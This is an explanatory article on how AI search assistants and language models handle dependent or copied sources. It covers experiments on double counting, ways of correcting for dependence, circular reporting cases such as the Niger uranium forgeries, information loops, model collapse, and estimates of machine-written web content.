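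These counts are small, and the 15 wrong answers amount to only three cases, because repeated calls with the same input mostly show that the model answers consistently. Qwen3-4B also picked the independent trial every time, and in two of the cases it wrongly credited the same-trial paper in all five calls. In the third, all five of its answers broke the formatting rules, so Krishna and colleagues didn't count them.

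Different instructions for the two tasks may also explain part of the gap. The instructions for picking the independent trial defined independence and excluded follow-ups and secondary analyses of the same study. The instructions for judging the evidence didn't define it, so GPT-5.5 may have used "independent corroboration" to mean support from another paper. That would still mislead a doctor who reads that a claim has independent corroboration, but it is a different failure from disregarding the stricter definition.

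Supplying the missing information corrected GPT-5.5's mistake in the kidney disease case. The researchers told it either that the two papers came from the same trial or that, as a general rule, papers from one trial don't corroborate each other independently. Either message reduced its wrong credits from 5 out of 5 to 0 out of 5. Qwen3-4B stayed at 5 out of 5 with both messages, so a vague definition can't fully explain its mistake.

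The same difference appeared in two later cases, about HIV treatment and lung cancer. Krishna and colleagues gave the models study identifiers and told them to group the papers by trial before judging the evidence. In each case, GPT-5.5 went from 4 wrong credits out of 5 to none, while Qwen3-4B again stayed at 5 out of 5. Both models still credited the independent trial in every call, so GPT-5.5 didn't improve simply by crediting nothing.

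## Counting origins instead of documents

GPT-5.5 stopped treating the second paper from a trial as additional evidence once Krishna and colleagues told it that both papers came from the same trial. Most corrections for double counting need this kind of information, and the retrieved pages may not contain it.

| Correction | What it must know |
|---|---|
| Delete duplicates | Which texts are the same |
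| Give each origin one contribution | Which texts share an origin |
| Discount for partial dependence | Which texts share an origin, and how closely their errors are related |
| Label sources by credibility | How often each source is right |
| Have agents debate, one per document | Nothing in advance, but the agents must spot bad evidence themselves |

### Deleting copies and grouping records

Deleting duplicates requires the least knowledge, but it can discard real agreement when honest sources use the same words. In Shao and colleagues' tests, each report was a sentence such as "The state is 1." When all the reports used the same wording apart from the answer, a program that deleted repeats cut six reports to at most two, one for each answer, even if their errors were independent. When every report was worded differently, the program deleted nothing, so it counted three reports separately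 even though they always gave the same answer.

Liu and colleagues propose grouping the records by origin before a language model reads them. A program removes exact copies within each group, joins the remaining passages into one record, and gives each group one limited contribution. For example, five pages about a bridge that all rely on the town register would become one record, which would keep a detail that only one page quotes from the register, such as the cost of the stone.

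In the mathematical version, A_G is the set of different passages in group G, and a function *a* turns each set into a contribution no larger than B. The total evidence is the sum over all groups:

E = Σ a(A_G)

Another copy adds nothing because it leaves A_G unchanged. A page with new details can change its group's contribution, but the group still contributes only once.

Calculating E requires knowing which facts belong together as well as the number of groups. A witness who saw one man break a window and drive off in a van connects the two events, while two witnesses who each saw a different event report the same facts without connecting them.

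Liu and colleagues also worked out that a wrong grouping can change the total by at most B times the number of groups that appear in only one of the correct and wrong versions. If a program wrongly splits one group into four, one group appears only in the correct version and four appear only in the wrong one, so the total can be off by up to 5B. This limit applies only to the total. A language model that reads the grouped records doesn't calculate E, so only experiments can show how it responds to them.

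### What happens when the grouping is wrong

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues took 160 words of evidence for one side of a contested question and presented them as either one record or four, keeping the words and their order the same. Four records overcounted the sources in the version where all the words came from a single document, and one record undercounted them in the version where the words came from four separate documents. They then compared how likely the model was to produce each of two complete answers, one for each side.

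The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the probability of the answer that the evidence supported. The first number in each cell is for 66 claims with evidence that people had sorted by hand, and the second is for 138 questions with evidence from web pages.

| Model | One document split into four records | Four documents merged into one record |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +26.4, +25.2 | −25.2, −24.7 |
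| Qwen3-4B | +20.6, +24.4 | −31.8, −31.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | +14.5, +10.3 | −9.1, −10.1 |
| Mistral-7B | +32.7, +25.2 | −31.2, −26.7 |

Splitting therefore added about 10 to 33 points of influence, and merging removed about 9 to 32. These ranges come from 39,168 trials on four small open models. The full study has 104,402 trials on six.

Part of the effect came from formatting, because four records have more headers and separators than one, which added 43 to 63 tokens to the prompt. In a stricter version, the prompt always had six slots and the same length, and the evidence filled either one slot or four. Spreading it over four slots still increased its influence in all 16 comparisons, but by only 0.6 to 13.3 points. In four of those comparisons, the increase was small enough that it could be due to chance. Real duplicates come with their own headers, so the larger effect measured without this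 control may be closer to what happens in practice.

The direction of the effect isn't always predictable either. Liu and colleagues repeated the six-slot test with their invented product descriptions. Splitting four texts based on one promotional brief into separate records increased their influence by 10 to 27 points in three models but reduced it by 4 points in Mistral-7B. Merging four texts with separate origins reduced their influence in three models but increased it by an average of 4 points in Qwen3-8B, where the effect depended heavily on the order of the records. Merging reduced the texts' influence by 41 points in the original order and increased it by 50 points in the reverse order.

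Grouping can therefore correct double counting or cause it, depending on whether the groups are right. Liu and colleagues supplied the groups themselves, so their experiment doesn't show that any system can find them. They treated web pages as separate if their domains, addresses and text differed. Some of those pages may still have shared an origin, in which case merging them would have been correct. A working system would have to infer the groups from text, and textual similarity doesn't reliably show whether sources share an origin.

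### Telling a model to count each source once

A simpler approach is to leave the records unchanged and tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this on the same 2,976 cases as before, in which two sources made three reports each and the prompt included all the information needed to calculate the correct probability. Each report had a reliability of 0.65, and the dependence between reports from the same source was 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1.

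The model's instruction was to take each source's earliest report, "count it once", and ignore that source's other reports. Shao and colleagues scored each answer by its *mismatch*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the exact one. An average mismatch of 0.01 corresponds to a typical miss of 10 percentage points, and 0.04 to a typical miss of 20.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly right answers without the instruction. They followed it in every case where it was given, and when the reports erred independently, it raised their average mismatch by 0.044, which is a typical miss of about 21 points. This increase shrank as reports from the same source became more dependent on each other, and it disappeared when they always matched.

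One case shows what they lost. Suppose yes and no start out equally likely, the first source reports yes, yes, yes, and the second reports no, yes, yes. If errors in the six reports are independent, the "no" cancels one "yes", and the remaining four make yes 92% likely. Under the instruction, the model keeps only the first report from each source, a yes and a no, so it answers 50%. The four discarded reports were real evidence, but they shared a label with earlier ones. The same rule could discard evidence from a newspaper that sends three reporters to three archives.

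Claude Haiku 5.5 also followed the instruction closely, in 2,805 of the 2,976 cases, but the effect depended on how much the reports overlapped.

| Dependence | Mismatch without instruction | Mismatch with instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0139 | 0.0434 | worse by 0.0295 |
| 0.3 | 0.0185 | 0.0251 | worse by 0.0066 |
| 0.6 | 0.0221 | 0.0126 | better by 0.0095 |
| 1 | 0.0312 | 0.0010 | better by 0.0302 |

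Without a rule for repeats, Haiku gives agreeing reports from one source too much weight at every level. A rule that ignores repeats corrects this when the three reports are effectively copies. When the reports are independent, the correct weight is 3. Haiku gives them 3.9 on its own, a much smaller error than the rule makes by cutting them to 1.

GPT-6 Luna did not follow the instruction, but its average mismatch on independent reports still fell from 0.0789 to 0.0648. Its answer matched the rule's in only 165 of 744 cases, and in 164 of those the rule's answer was the starting probability, which Luna often repeats anyway. The instruction seems to have moved some of Luna's other answers away from the starting probability and closer to the right one.

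A developer who checked only whether models obeyed the instruction would have ranked Opus and Sol first and Luna last, even though on independent reports the instruction helped Luna most and Opus and Sol least. Shao and colleagues recommend running a model with and without the instruction on questions with known outcomes, then comparing its accuracy. Their version of this test takes 5,952 requests for one model. Their full set of tests is more than twice as large and cost between $0.43 and $80.06 per commercial model.

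A gentler note was safer but helped less. It told the models that copies add nothing, that different reports from one source may add something, and that they should avoid counting too much or too little. It raised no commercial model's average mismatch by more than 0.0002. But when reports from one source always matched, it improved Haiku by only 0.0027, about a tenth of the blunt rule's improvement. Listing the reports under a heading for each source made little difference on average.

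Warning a model that reports are copies doesn't always change its judgment. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* added a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. With the note, the judge model Flash accepted the claim 79% of the time after three copies and 20% after ten. When the reports were worded differently, it accepted the claim 97% of the time despite the note. The note made no significant difference for phi4 or Llama 3.2.

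Letting the judges answer "unsure" didn't protect them from repetition either. Without any note, Gemini Pro accepted lies about invented people 11% of the time after one report, 59% after three identical copies, and 100% after three differently worded reports.

### Discounts for partial dependence

Partly dependent reports from the same source should count for more than copies, which add nothing to the first report, but less than independent reports, which each count in full. In the setup by Shao and colleagues, the second agreeing report from a source counts as 0.527 of an independent report when the dependence is 0.3, and the third counts as 0.176. When the dependence is 0.6, these values fall to 0.243 and 0.031.

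*Split the Labor* (2026) proposes a formula that could apply such a discount outside the language model. The model interprets each source, and a program combines the results. The program works with *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds, because independent evidence then adds up instead of multiplying:

log-odds = starting log-odds + Σ κⱼ · (sum of the evidence in block j)

κⱼ is the discount for block j, a group of sources that may depend on one another. If κⱼ is 1, every report in the block counts in full. Counting every report in full gives the true probability only if the reports are independent, the program uses the sources' exact error rates, and how it sorts sources into reliability classes carries no information about the answer.

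A single discount per block can't always give the right answer, because the right discount depends on what the reports say as well as where they came from. Three agreeing reports at a dependence of 0.3 count as 1.702 independent ones, so κ should be 1.702/3, or about 0.57. But if two of the reports say yes and one says no, Shao and colleagues show that the source counts as exactly one "yes" report at any dependence below 1. Without a discount, the "no" cancels one "yes" and leaves the other, so κ should be 1.

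*Consensus Is Not Evidence*, an anonymous 2026 paper, bases its discount on shared documents. It tested accuracy on tasks where several agents had retrieved partly overlapping material. Shao and colleagues describe the discount this way, where *o* is a report's total overlap with all the others and λ sets the strength:

weight = 1/(1 + λo)

The overlap between two reports is the number of documents they share divided by the total number of different documents they use. If one agent reads documents A, B and C and another reads B, C and D, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. With λ set at 2, each report gets a weight of 0.5, so together they count as one report.

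That setting over-penalises exact copies. Two reports based on identical documents get a third of a vote each, so together they count for less than one report. Three count for 0.6 of a vote in total, and ten for about 0.53. Each extra copy lowers the total, so someone could weaken a true claim by copying it. With λ set to 1, any number of identical reports would count as exactly one. Shao and colleagues used 2 when they adapted the discount to their own cases, so its results there may not reflect how well the complete method works.

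According to Liu and colleagues, Rahadi's position paper *Counting copies as evidence* (2026) proposes starting a step earlier, by estimating a graph of which texts came from which, then calculating an effective number of independent pieces of evidence and giving clusters of copies less weight in the vote. Errors in the graph would make these weights less accurate.

*Copies or Sources?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could make the adjustment when told in the prompt where reports came from. It used simulated sensors, so the correct probability was known, and compared separate readings with copies and with model-written summaries. According to Shao and colleagues, the statements about sources sometimes also reduced the effect of distinct documents, by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds. This is a loss of good evidence, though it shifts a probability near 50% by only 1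 to 3 percentage points.

### Labelling credible sources

A system that doesn't know which pages share an origin might still know which publishers are usually reliable. Ge, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), using a dataset called CONFACT. They turned fact-checked claims into yes/no questions, searched Google for each one, and kept the 611 for which GPT-4 found pages supporting each answer. One claim was that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over remarks by President Macron. An Iranian news agency reported that he had, while the BBC reported that he was taking legal action over the story.

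The credibility ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets. Ge and colleagues used them to remove unreliable pages, to rank reliable pages higher, or to put a description of the publisher next to each passage. The scores below are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to true and false claims.

| Method | Llama-3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from all passages, no ratings | 66.1 | 70.8 |
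| Answer from each passage, then take a majority vote | 46.0 | 45.8 |
| Remove unreliable sources | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| Rank credible sources higher | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| Describe the source next to each passage | 68.0 | 73.1 |

Majority voting did worst, although its ordinary accuracy was almost 80%. Most of the claims were false, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right 79.5% of the time.

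Describing the sources helped a little. Llama-3.1's best result was 69.3, with descriptions that a language model had written for publishers the website didn't cover. The paper's text puts the improvement in F1 for Llama-3.1 at ten points, but its results show about three. Ranking by credibility lowered the scores, possibly because the most reputable page isn't always the one with the relevant evidence. In a small test, four researchers acting as fact-checkers were right about half the time with or without the ratings.

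These ratings don't measure whether sources depend on each other. If six reputable newspapers print the same mistaken agency story, a credibility label makes each copy more persuasive. CONFACT doesn't record which pages copied others, so it can't show how often this happened. Ratings would help most when the copies come from unreliable sites and a reliable site disagrees with them.

### Debate among agents

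Debate is an attempt to resolve conflicts between sources without labels or known origins. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Han Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MADAM-RAG, which gives each retrieved document to a separate agent. Each agent answers from its own document, and an aggregator model combines their answers and explanations. The agents then see the result and can revise their answers over several rounds.

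Processing the documents separately stops a long or repeated text from crowding out a short one before the short one is considered. MADAM-RAG outperformed strong RAG baselines by up to 11.4 percentage points on ambiguous questions with several valid answers, and by up to 15.8 points on questions where some documents contained misinformation.

But assigning one agent to each document still counts every copy separately. If five pages copy the wrong date and one careful page gives the right one, five agents will support the wrong date. None can detect the copying at the start, because each has read only one page. The aggregator might notice that the explanations all rely on the same evidence, but the procedure gives it no information about where that evidence came from. The paper reports that a substantial gap remains when support for the competing answers becomes more unequal.

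Agreement at the end of a debate is also weaker evidence than agreement at the start. Once the agents have seen the combined answer, they may change their own answers because of a good argument or because most of the others disagree. A system that reports how many agents agreed should therefore count their first answers, though these are only as independent as the documents they are based on.

### Copies counted twice or corroboration discarded

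When a system doesn't know how dependent its sources are, it must risk one mistake or the other. Shao and colleagues calculated the average mismatch of several simple rules in their setup, without using a language model.

| Rule | Dependence 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report | 0 | 0.0092 | 0.0209 | 0.0296 |
| Count each source's first report | 0.0447 | 0.0235 | 0.0117 | 0 |
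| Count each source's majority answer once | 0.0188 | 0.0052 | 0.0012 | 0 |
| Discount by overlap (λ = 2) | 0.0418 | 0.0228 | 0.0131 | 0.0043 |

Counting every report is better than keeping only the first from each source when the dependence is 0.3 or less, and worse when it is 0.6 or more. The best compromise in the table is to take the majority answer within each source and count it once. This beats counting every report at every level except full independence, and its worst result is the least bad of the four. It is never worse than keeping the first report, which gives a source's whole vote to whichever report was published or retrieved first.

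This ranking comes from cases with two sources, three reports each and a reliability of 0.65, so it may change with other numbers. The rule also requires the system to identify which reports come from the same source. If it groups six independent pages by mistake, it counts six votes as one.

Whether it is worse to treat copies as independent reports or independent reports as copies depends on the measure. With six agreeing reports, the first mistake gives 97.6% confidence instead of 65%, and the second gives 65% instead of 97.6%, so the mismatch is 32.6 percentage points in both cases. The logarithmic score, another standard measure, penalises confident errors more heavily. Under that score, the penalty for treating copies as independent is about twice the penalty for the reverse mistake (0.68 against 0.33).

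For a search assistant, counting copies separately usually seems worse than treating independent sources as one. A user who sees 65% has a reason to check further, while one who sees 97.6% will probably stop. But merging independent sources can sometimes be the worse mistake. If six doctors independently report the same dangerous side effect, a system that counts their reports as one could delay a warning.

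Engineers who combine sensor readings face the same choice when they don't know how the sensors' errors are related. Shao and colleagues point to covariance intersection, a 1997 method that gives up some information to avoid overstating the precision of the combined estimate. An assistant could be cautious and still tell the user more by giving both probabilities, one assuming the pages share an origin and one assuming they don't. The user would then know to check whether they do.

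## How a machine-written error can return as a source

Checking whether pages share an origin is harder when that origin is an AI system's earlier answer, which may have appeared only in a private chat. If someone publishes a wrong answer and a search engine indexes it, an AI system can cite it as a source in a later answer. This cycle is an *information loop*. People created similar loops long before AI systems existed.

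### Circular reporting

Journalists and intelligence analysts also call false corroboration *circular reporting*. A famous case preceded the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. In October 2001, the CIA reported that Niger had agreed to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq. The CIA issued a more detailed report in February 2002 and another in March. The Pentagon's intelligence agency produced its own report. In September 2002, the British government said it had intelligence that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa.

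The first two CIA reports came from the same foreign intelligence service, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*. The third did too. The Los Angeles Times' *Niger Uranium Rumors Wouldn’t Die* (2006) concluded that the seemingly independent reports drew on forged documents that an Italian former spy had been trying to sell. A US intelligence official described the reports as "the same bad information coming in different doors."

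Some analysts found the claim more convincing because the text of the supposed sales agreement matched earlier intelligence about an Iraqi ambassador's trip to Niger. That match is weak evidence if the forger could have known about the trip.

Investigators repeatedly went to Africa and found no evidence of a sale, but the reports kept coming. One said that barrels of uranium were waiting in a warehouse in Benin. A US defense attaché visited in December 2002 and saw what appeared to be bales of cotton, yet the Pentagon's agency was still citing the original report six months later.

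The forgery came to light when the International Atomic Energy Agency checked copies of the documents it had received in February 2003. One of its officials noticed that a letter dated 2000 referred to Niger's constitution of 1965, and a Google search turned up a newspaper article showing that Niger had changed its constitution in 1999. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that a Senate committee later faulted the CIA for not obtaining and examining the documents until well after they became available.

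Some of the reports may not have come from the forgeries. British officials say they had more than one source, although they refused to show the CIA their raw intelligence. Accounts of France's role conflict. The Los Angeles Times reports that French specialists immediately recognised the documents as fakes in 2002, while Talking Points Memo quotes the Senate committee's finding that France had based its initial assessment on the same documents.

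In the Niger case, a false claim spread from one set of documents. On Wikipedia, a claim can also return to where it started, a process the cartoonist Randall Munroe named *citogenesis* in 2011. In 2007, an editor wrote in the article on rabbits that people in parts of northern Canada often call a group of rabbits a "fluffle". The claim disappeared from the article in 2010 and came back in 2015, this time with a source dated 2011. In 2023, the linguist Ben Zimmer traced the word to the 2007 edit.

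Deleting the claim was not enough, because copies survived elsewhere and later looked like independent support. An error can be even harder to remove once a reputable source repeats it. In 2009, Wikipedia's article on a Casio watch began giving the wrong release year, 1991, and the BBC repeated it in 2011. Primary sources repeatedly confirmed that the year was 1989, but the BBC's reputation kept the error in place. The article was corrected only after the broadcaster KSNV reported on the mistake in 2019.

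### The links of the loop

An AI system's mistake can follow the same route. Suppose an assistant reads a correct page about the bridge but swaps two digits and answers 1894. A travel blogger copies the date, a search engine indexes the blog, and another user's assistant finds it. That assistant answers 1894, citing the blog, and the second user puts the date on another website. Two websites now give the wrong date, and both got it from the first assistant's error rather than from a historical source.

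| Link | What breaks it |
|---|---|
| An assistant gives a wrong answer | It answers correctly or admits that it doesn't know |
| Someone publishes the answer | The reader checks it first, or keeps it private |
| A search engine indexes the page and ranks it highly | The engine leaves it out, ranks it below better pages, or groups it with a duplicate |
| An assistant retrieves the page and repeats the error | It finds better evidence, or traces the date and finds no source |
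| Someone publishes the new answer | The new reader checks it or keeps it private |

Completely breaking any one link stops the loop, but weakening several can also be enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that assistants retrieve a wrong page for 50 answers during its lifetime and repeat its error in 20% of them, and that 5% of those wrong answers are published as new pages. The page then produces 50 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.5 new wrong pages on average. Each new page also produces 0.5 more on average, so one original error leads to about two wrong pages in total, including the first. If assistants retrieved each page for 200 answers instead, it would produce two new wrong pages on average, and the error would keep spreading until something else stopped it.

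The first link clearly exists, because a model can retrieve documents and still add claims that they don't support. *When Retrieval Makes an Answer Sound Safer Than It Is* cites a 2023 audit of four AI search engines in which citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences on average. That figure isn't an error rate for current assistants, because an unsupported sentence can still be true and the systems date from 2023. But one wrong sentence can start the loop if someone publishes it.

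### Citations and readers' trust

Readers can break the loop at the second link by checking an answer before they repeat it. Citations should make checking easier, but they may also make it seem unnecessary. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how citations affect trust.

The researchers recruited 303 people online in March 2024. Each person asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, some saw one, and some saw five. Some of those who saw citations got links from a Google search for pages relevant to the answer. The others got random links that the system had found for earlier participants' questions. The citations could not have influenced the answers, because the system looked for them only after ChatGPT had replied.

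Average trust in an answer was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant, so it isn't clear that people trusted an answer with five citations more than an answer with one.

Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, but the effect was small. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, they estimated that relevant citations added 0.394 points and that making them random took away 0.268. Random citations therefore added about 0.13 points, roughly a third of the gain from relevant ones. The analysis also treats all 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten and one person's ratings probably resemble each other. This is the same mistake as counting copies as independent sources, and it may make the results look more certain than they are.

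Participants checked citations in only 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had any. Checking just meant hovering over a citation to see its web address. Participants who checked trusted the answers less, but they may have checked because they already had doubts. When they checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations.

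Sources can also protect readers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that people relied less on incorrect answers when sources were provided. Both results can hold, since citations could raise trust in answers overall and still help people catch some of the wrong ones. Neither finding shows how often people publish what an assistant tells them, which matters more for the loop.

### Why this isn't model collapse

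*Model collapse* is a loss of diversity and accuracy that can occur when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models. It resembles an information loop but requires retraining, whereas an information loop can occur without any change to the model's parameters. The wrong date can appear in an answer as soon as a search engine indexes the blog, and it can disappear if the blogger corrects it.

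*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) explains that models trained on earlier models' output lose rare information first. Suppose one text in a thousand mentions a particular fact. If a model reproduces these proportions perfectly and writes a thousand texts for its successor, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them mentions the fact. A successor trained only on those texts can't learn it, nor can any later model trained the same way. Common information lasts longer, but the output gradually becomes less varied.

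The researchers tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next version on that dataset, and repeated the process. When they kept none of the original articles, the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts real text, rose from 20 to 28. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly. That version also trained for twice as many passes through the data, so the original articles may not explain all of the difference.

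Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that perplexity in this widely discussed experiment rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above its starting point. They also argue that many predictions of collapse assume that developers delete all their earlier data before training each new model, which developers have little reason to do.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested what happens when developers keep earlier data instead of replacing it. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, errors increased from one model to the next. When they added the new stories to the old ones, errors stayed level or fell. Dataset size alone didn't explain the difference, since an equally large dataset made entirely of model output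 still led to worse models.

They also proved a version of this result for simple linear models. If new data replaces old data, each round adds the same amount of error, so after n rounds the total is n times the first round's error. If the data accumulates, round i adds only 1/i² as much as the first, and the total can never exceed:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

A third option is to let the dataset grow but leave out the original data. Round i then adds 1/i as much error as the first. Those amounts also shrink, but their sum has no upper limit, so the error keeps growing slowly. Both the original data and the size of the dataset therefore matter. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) calls it a "pleasant surprise" that developers can avoid collapse by keeping the original data as the dataset grows, without separating real data from synthetic data.

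Other research is less reassuring. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that collapse generally persists when models are trained on a mix of real and synthetic data, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), a synthetic share as low as 0.1% can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows.

Much of this disagreement comes from different definitions of "collapse". Schaeffer and colleagues found eight in 28 papers. *Strong Model Collapse* finds that a model trained on mixed data does worse than one trained on the same amount of real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether errors keep growing from round to round and find that they don't have to. A model could therefore be permanently worse than one trained only on real data without continuing to decline. The two papers that play down the danger aren't fully independent, because Schaeffer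 is an author of both, but even these papers treat the loss of rare information as a real threat.

### A small model of the loop

The following model is the author's own illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose many pages give an opening date for the bridge, and a share s of them say 1894 while the rest say 1849. An assistant reads five pages at random and gives the date that most of them state. It is wrong if at least three of the five pages are wrong, which happens with probability:

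f(s) = 10s³(1 − s)² + 5s⁴(1 − s) + s⁵

The three terms are the chances of reading exactly three, four and five wrong pages. The assistant is wrong 31.7% of the time if 40% of pages are wrong, and 68.3% of the time if 60% are. Following the majority helps when most pages are right and hurts when most are wrong, as with Condorcet's juries.

Now suppose that in each round, pages written from the assistant's answers replace a random 20% of all pages. The new share of wrong pages is:

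new share = 0.8s + 0.2f(s)

| Share of wrong pages at the start | After one round | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38.3% | 15.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 61.7% | 84.8% |

Errors on fewer than half of the pages become rarer and those on more than half spread, so the loop can reduce errors as well as amplify them. This happens because the assistant takes a majority vote, which pushes the pages towards agreement whether or not they agree on the right date. If it copied one random page instead, its answers would be wrong as often as the pages are, and the share of wrong pages would stay the same on average.

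Independent reporting can reverse the growth. Suppose that in each round, people who have looked for the date themselves replace a further share h of the pages, and that they are wrong 10% of the time. The formula becomes:

new share = (0.8 − h)s + 0.2f(s) + 0.1h

Starting from 60%, the share of wrong pages rises to 60.7% after one round if h is 2%, and falls to 56.7% if h is 10%. It stays at 60% if h is about 3.3%.

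A small difference in h leads to very different outcomes over many rounds. With h at 2%, the share of wrong pages eventually settles at about 91%. With h at 10%, it settles at about 3%, which is lower than the reporters' error rate because the majority vote filters out most of their mistakes. If h is above about 4.6%, wrong pages lose their majority however many there were at the start. With h at 2%, errors still grow if they start on more than about 55% of pages, so a little independent reporting barely moves the tipping point.

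Research on model collapse has found similar thresholds. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) shows that newly collected real data prevents collapse if it has enough weight in training, and *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) finds that training stays stable if the ratio of human to synthetic data is high enough. These results concern training, so they don't confirm the percentages here, but they suggest that a steady supply of new human data can matter more than a single clean collection at the start. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) recommends always keeping some human data, and limiting synthetic data to 10% for medical, legal and financial reasoning.

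Unlike in the illustration, assistants don't read pages at random. A search engine may show everyone the same few pages, or favour machine-written pages over human ones, and a wrong page at the top of the results could do far more damage than its share of the web suggests. Language models also don't always follow the majority. They can be influenced by the order of the pages, rely on what they learned in training, or report that the sources disagree. The illustration also assumes that people publish right and wrong answers equally often and that nobody goes back to correct a page. If the wrong pages gave several different dates instead of one, the right date could be the most common even if it appeared on less than half of the pages.

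The illustration also leaves out how an error gets onto half of the pages. A new mistake usually starts on one page. If that page is one of a hundred about the bridge, an assistant that reads five different pages will find at most one wrong date. If it follows the majority, it will always give the right date, so it can't spread the error. But if the blogger's page is the first about the bridge, the share of wrong pages starts at 100%. The loop is therefore most dangerous for obscure subjects, where a single published answer can be all that the next assistant finds.

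## Whether search favours machine-written text

A published wrong answer can return as a source only if a search system retrieves it. How often systems retrieve machine-written pages depends on how many exist and on whether search picks them disproportionately often. If 40 of the 100 pages about a bridge are machine-written, search favours them when they fill more than 40% of the results.

### How much of the web is machine-written

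Few machine-written pages are labelled as such. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) checked 200 pages that a program had flagged as probably machine-written and found that none disclosed any use of AI. Researchers therefore rely on detectors, programs that look for patterns of wording more common in language models' output than in human writing.

In Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-text detector called Open Pangram on 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026, taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The detector flagged 10% of all the pages, and over a third of those published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The second figure is less certain because the researchers could find a publication date for only 10 to 15% of pages.

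In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used the same archive but estimated a much higher share, with about 24% of pages in August 2026 containing text that AI had written or edited. Their sample of 5.1 million pages goes back to 2019 and covers all languages, and they corrected for the detectors' mistakes.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a correction works. Suppose a detector flags 70% of machine-written pages and, by mistake, 2% of human ones. If it flags 19% of all pages, the true share p must satisfy:

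0.70p + 0.02(1 − p) = 0.19

This gives a p of 25%, so the raw count was too low. Visokay and colleagues estimated the false alarm rate partly from pages archived before 2022, when people wrote nearly everything, and the rate of missed pages from texts of known authorship.

The correction may explain part of the gap between 10% and 24%. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which may explain some more of it. Including other languages doesn't explain the gap, because they found more AI text on English pages than on others.

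Estimates for new pages are higher still. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers only English-language articles with a publication date. Averaging three detectors, it classes 49.9% of articles from the first quarter of 2026 as primarily AI-generated, almost the same as a year earlier. The share for the whole web could still be much lower, because many pages date from before 2022.

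Machine-written text is also spread unevenly across websites. In early 2026, Open Pangram flagged about 9% of .com pages in the Pew study, 5% of .org pages, and 1% of .edu and .gov pages. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. In the top group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained AI text. In the bottom group, which includes small businesses, local clubs and personal sites, 27.5% did. A search on an obscure question may well lead to pages in the bottom group.

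### What AI assistants cite

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) collected the pages that ChatGPT cited in response to about 1,000 questions. The detector GPTZero classified 38.9% of the pages as AI-written in January 2026 and 42.7% in June.

These figures depend heavily on the mix of questions. More than four fifths of the questions ask for a comparison of products, brands or places, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco. For those questions, the June figure was 45.8%, compared with 27.5% for the rest. If each kind of question had supplied half of the pages, the overall figure would have been about 37%.

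Druck and Smith also count a page as AI-written if GPTZero labels it "Mixed", so the total can include articles that a person wrote with some AI help. In Graphite's own tests, GPTZero misclassified fewer than 2% of articles, but those tests left out articles that AI had drafted and people had edited. Both work for Graphite, which sells search marketing and has a commercial interest in how AI systems choose sources. The firm also writes that AI-generated articles "largely do not appear in Google and ChatGPT", citing another of its studies. That is hard to reconcile with a share of around 40%, unless the two studies counted very different things.

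Allaham and Diakopoulos of Northwestern University asked four assistants 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The researchers could read 19,154 of the 26,266 pages the assistants cited, and the detector Pangram classified about 16% of those as AI-generated.

| Assistant | Share of cited pages classed as AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
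| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

ChatGPT's figure is probably a little low, because it matches 765 flagged pages divided by all 10,453 pages ChatGPT cited, including those the researchers couldn't read. If they read the same proportion of ChatGPT's pages as of the whole collection, the flagged share of readable pages would be about 10%.

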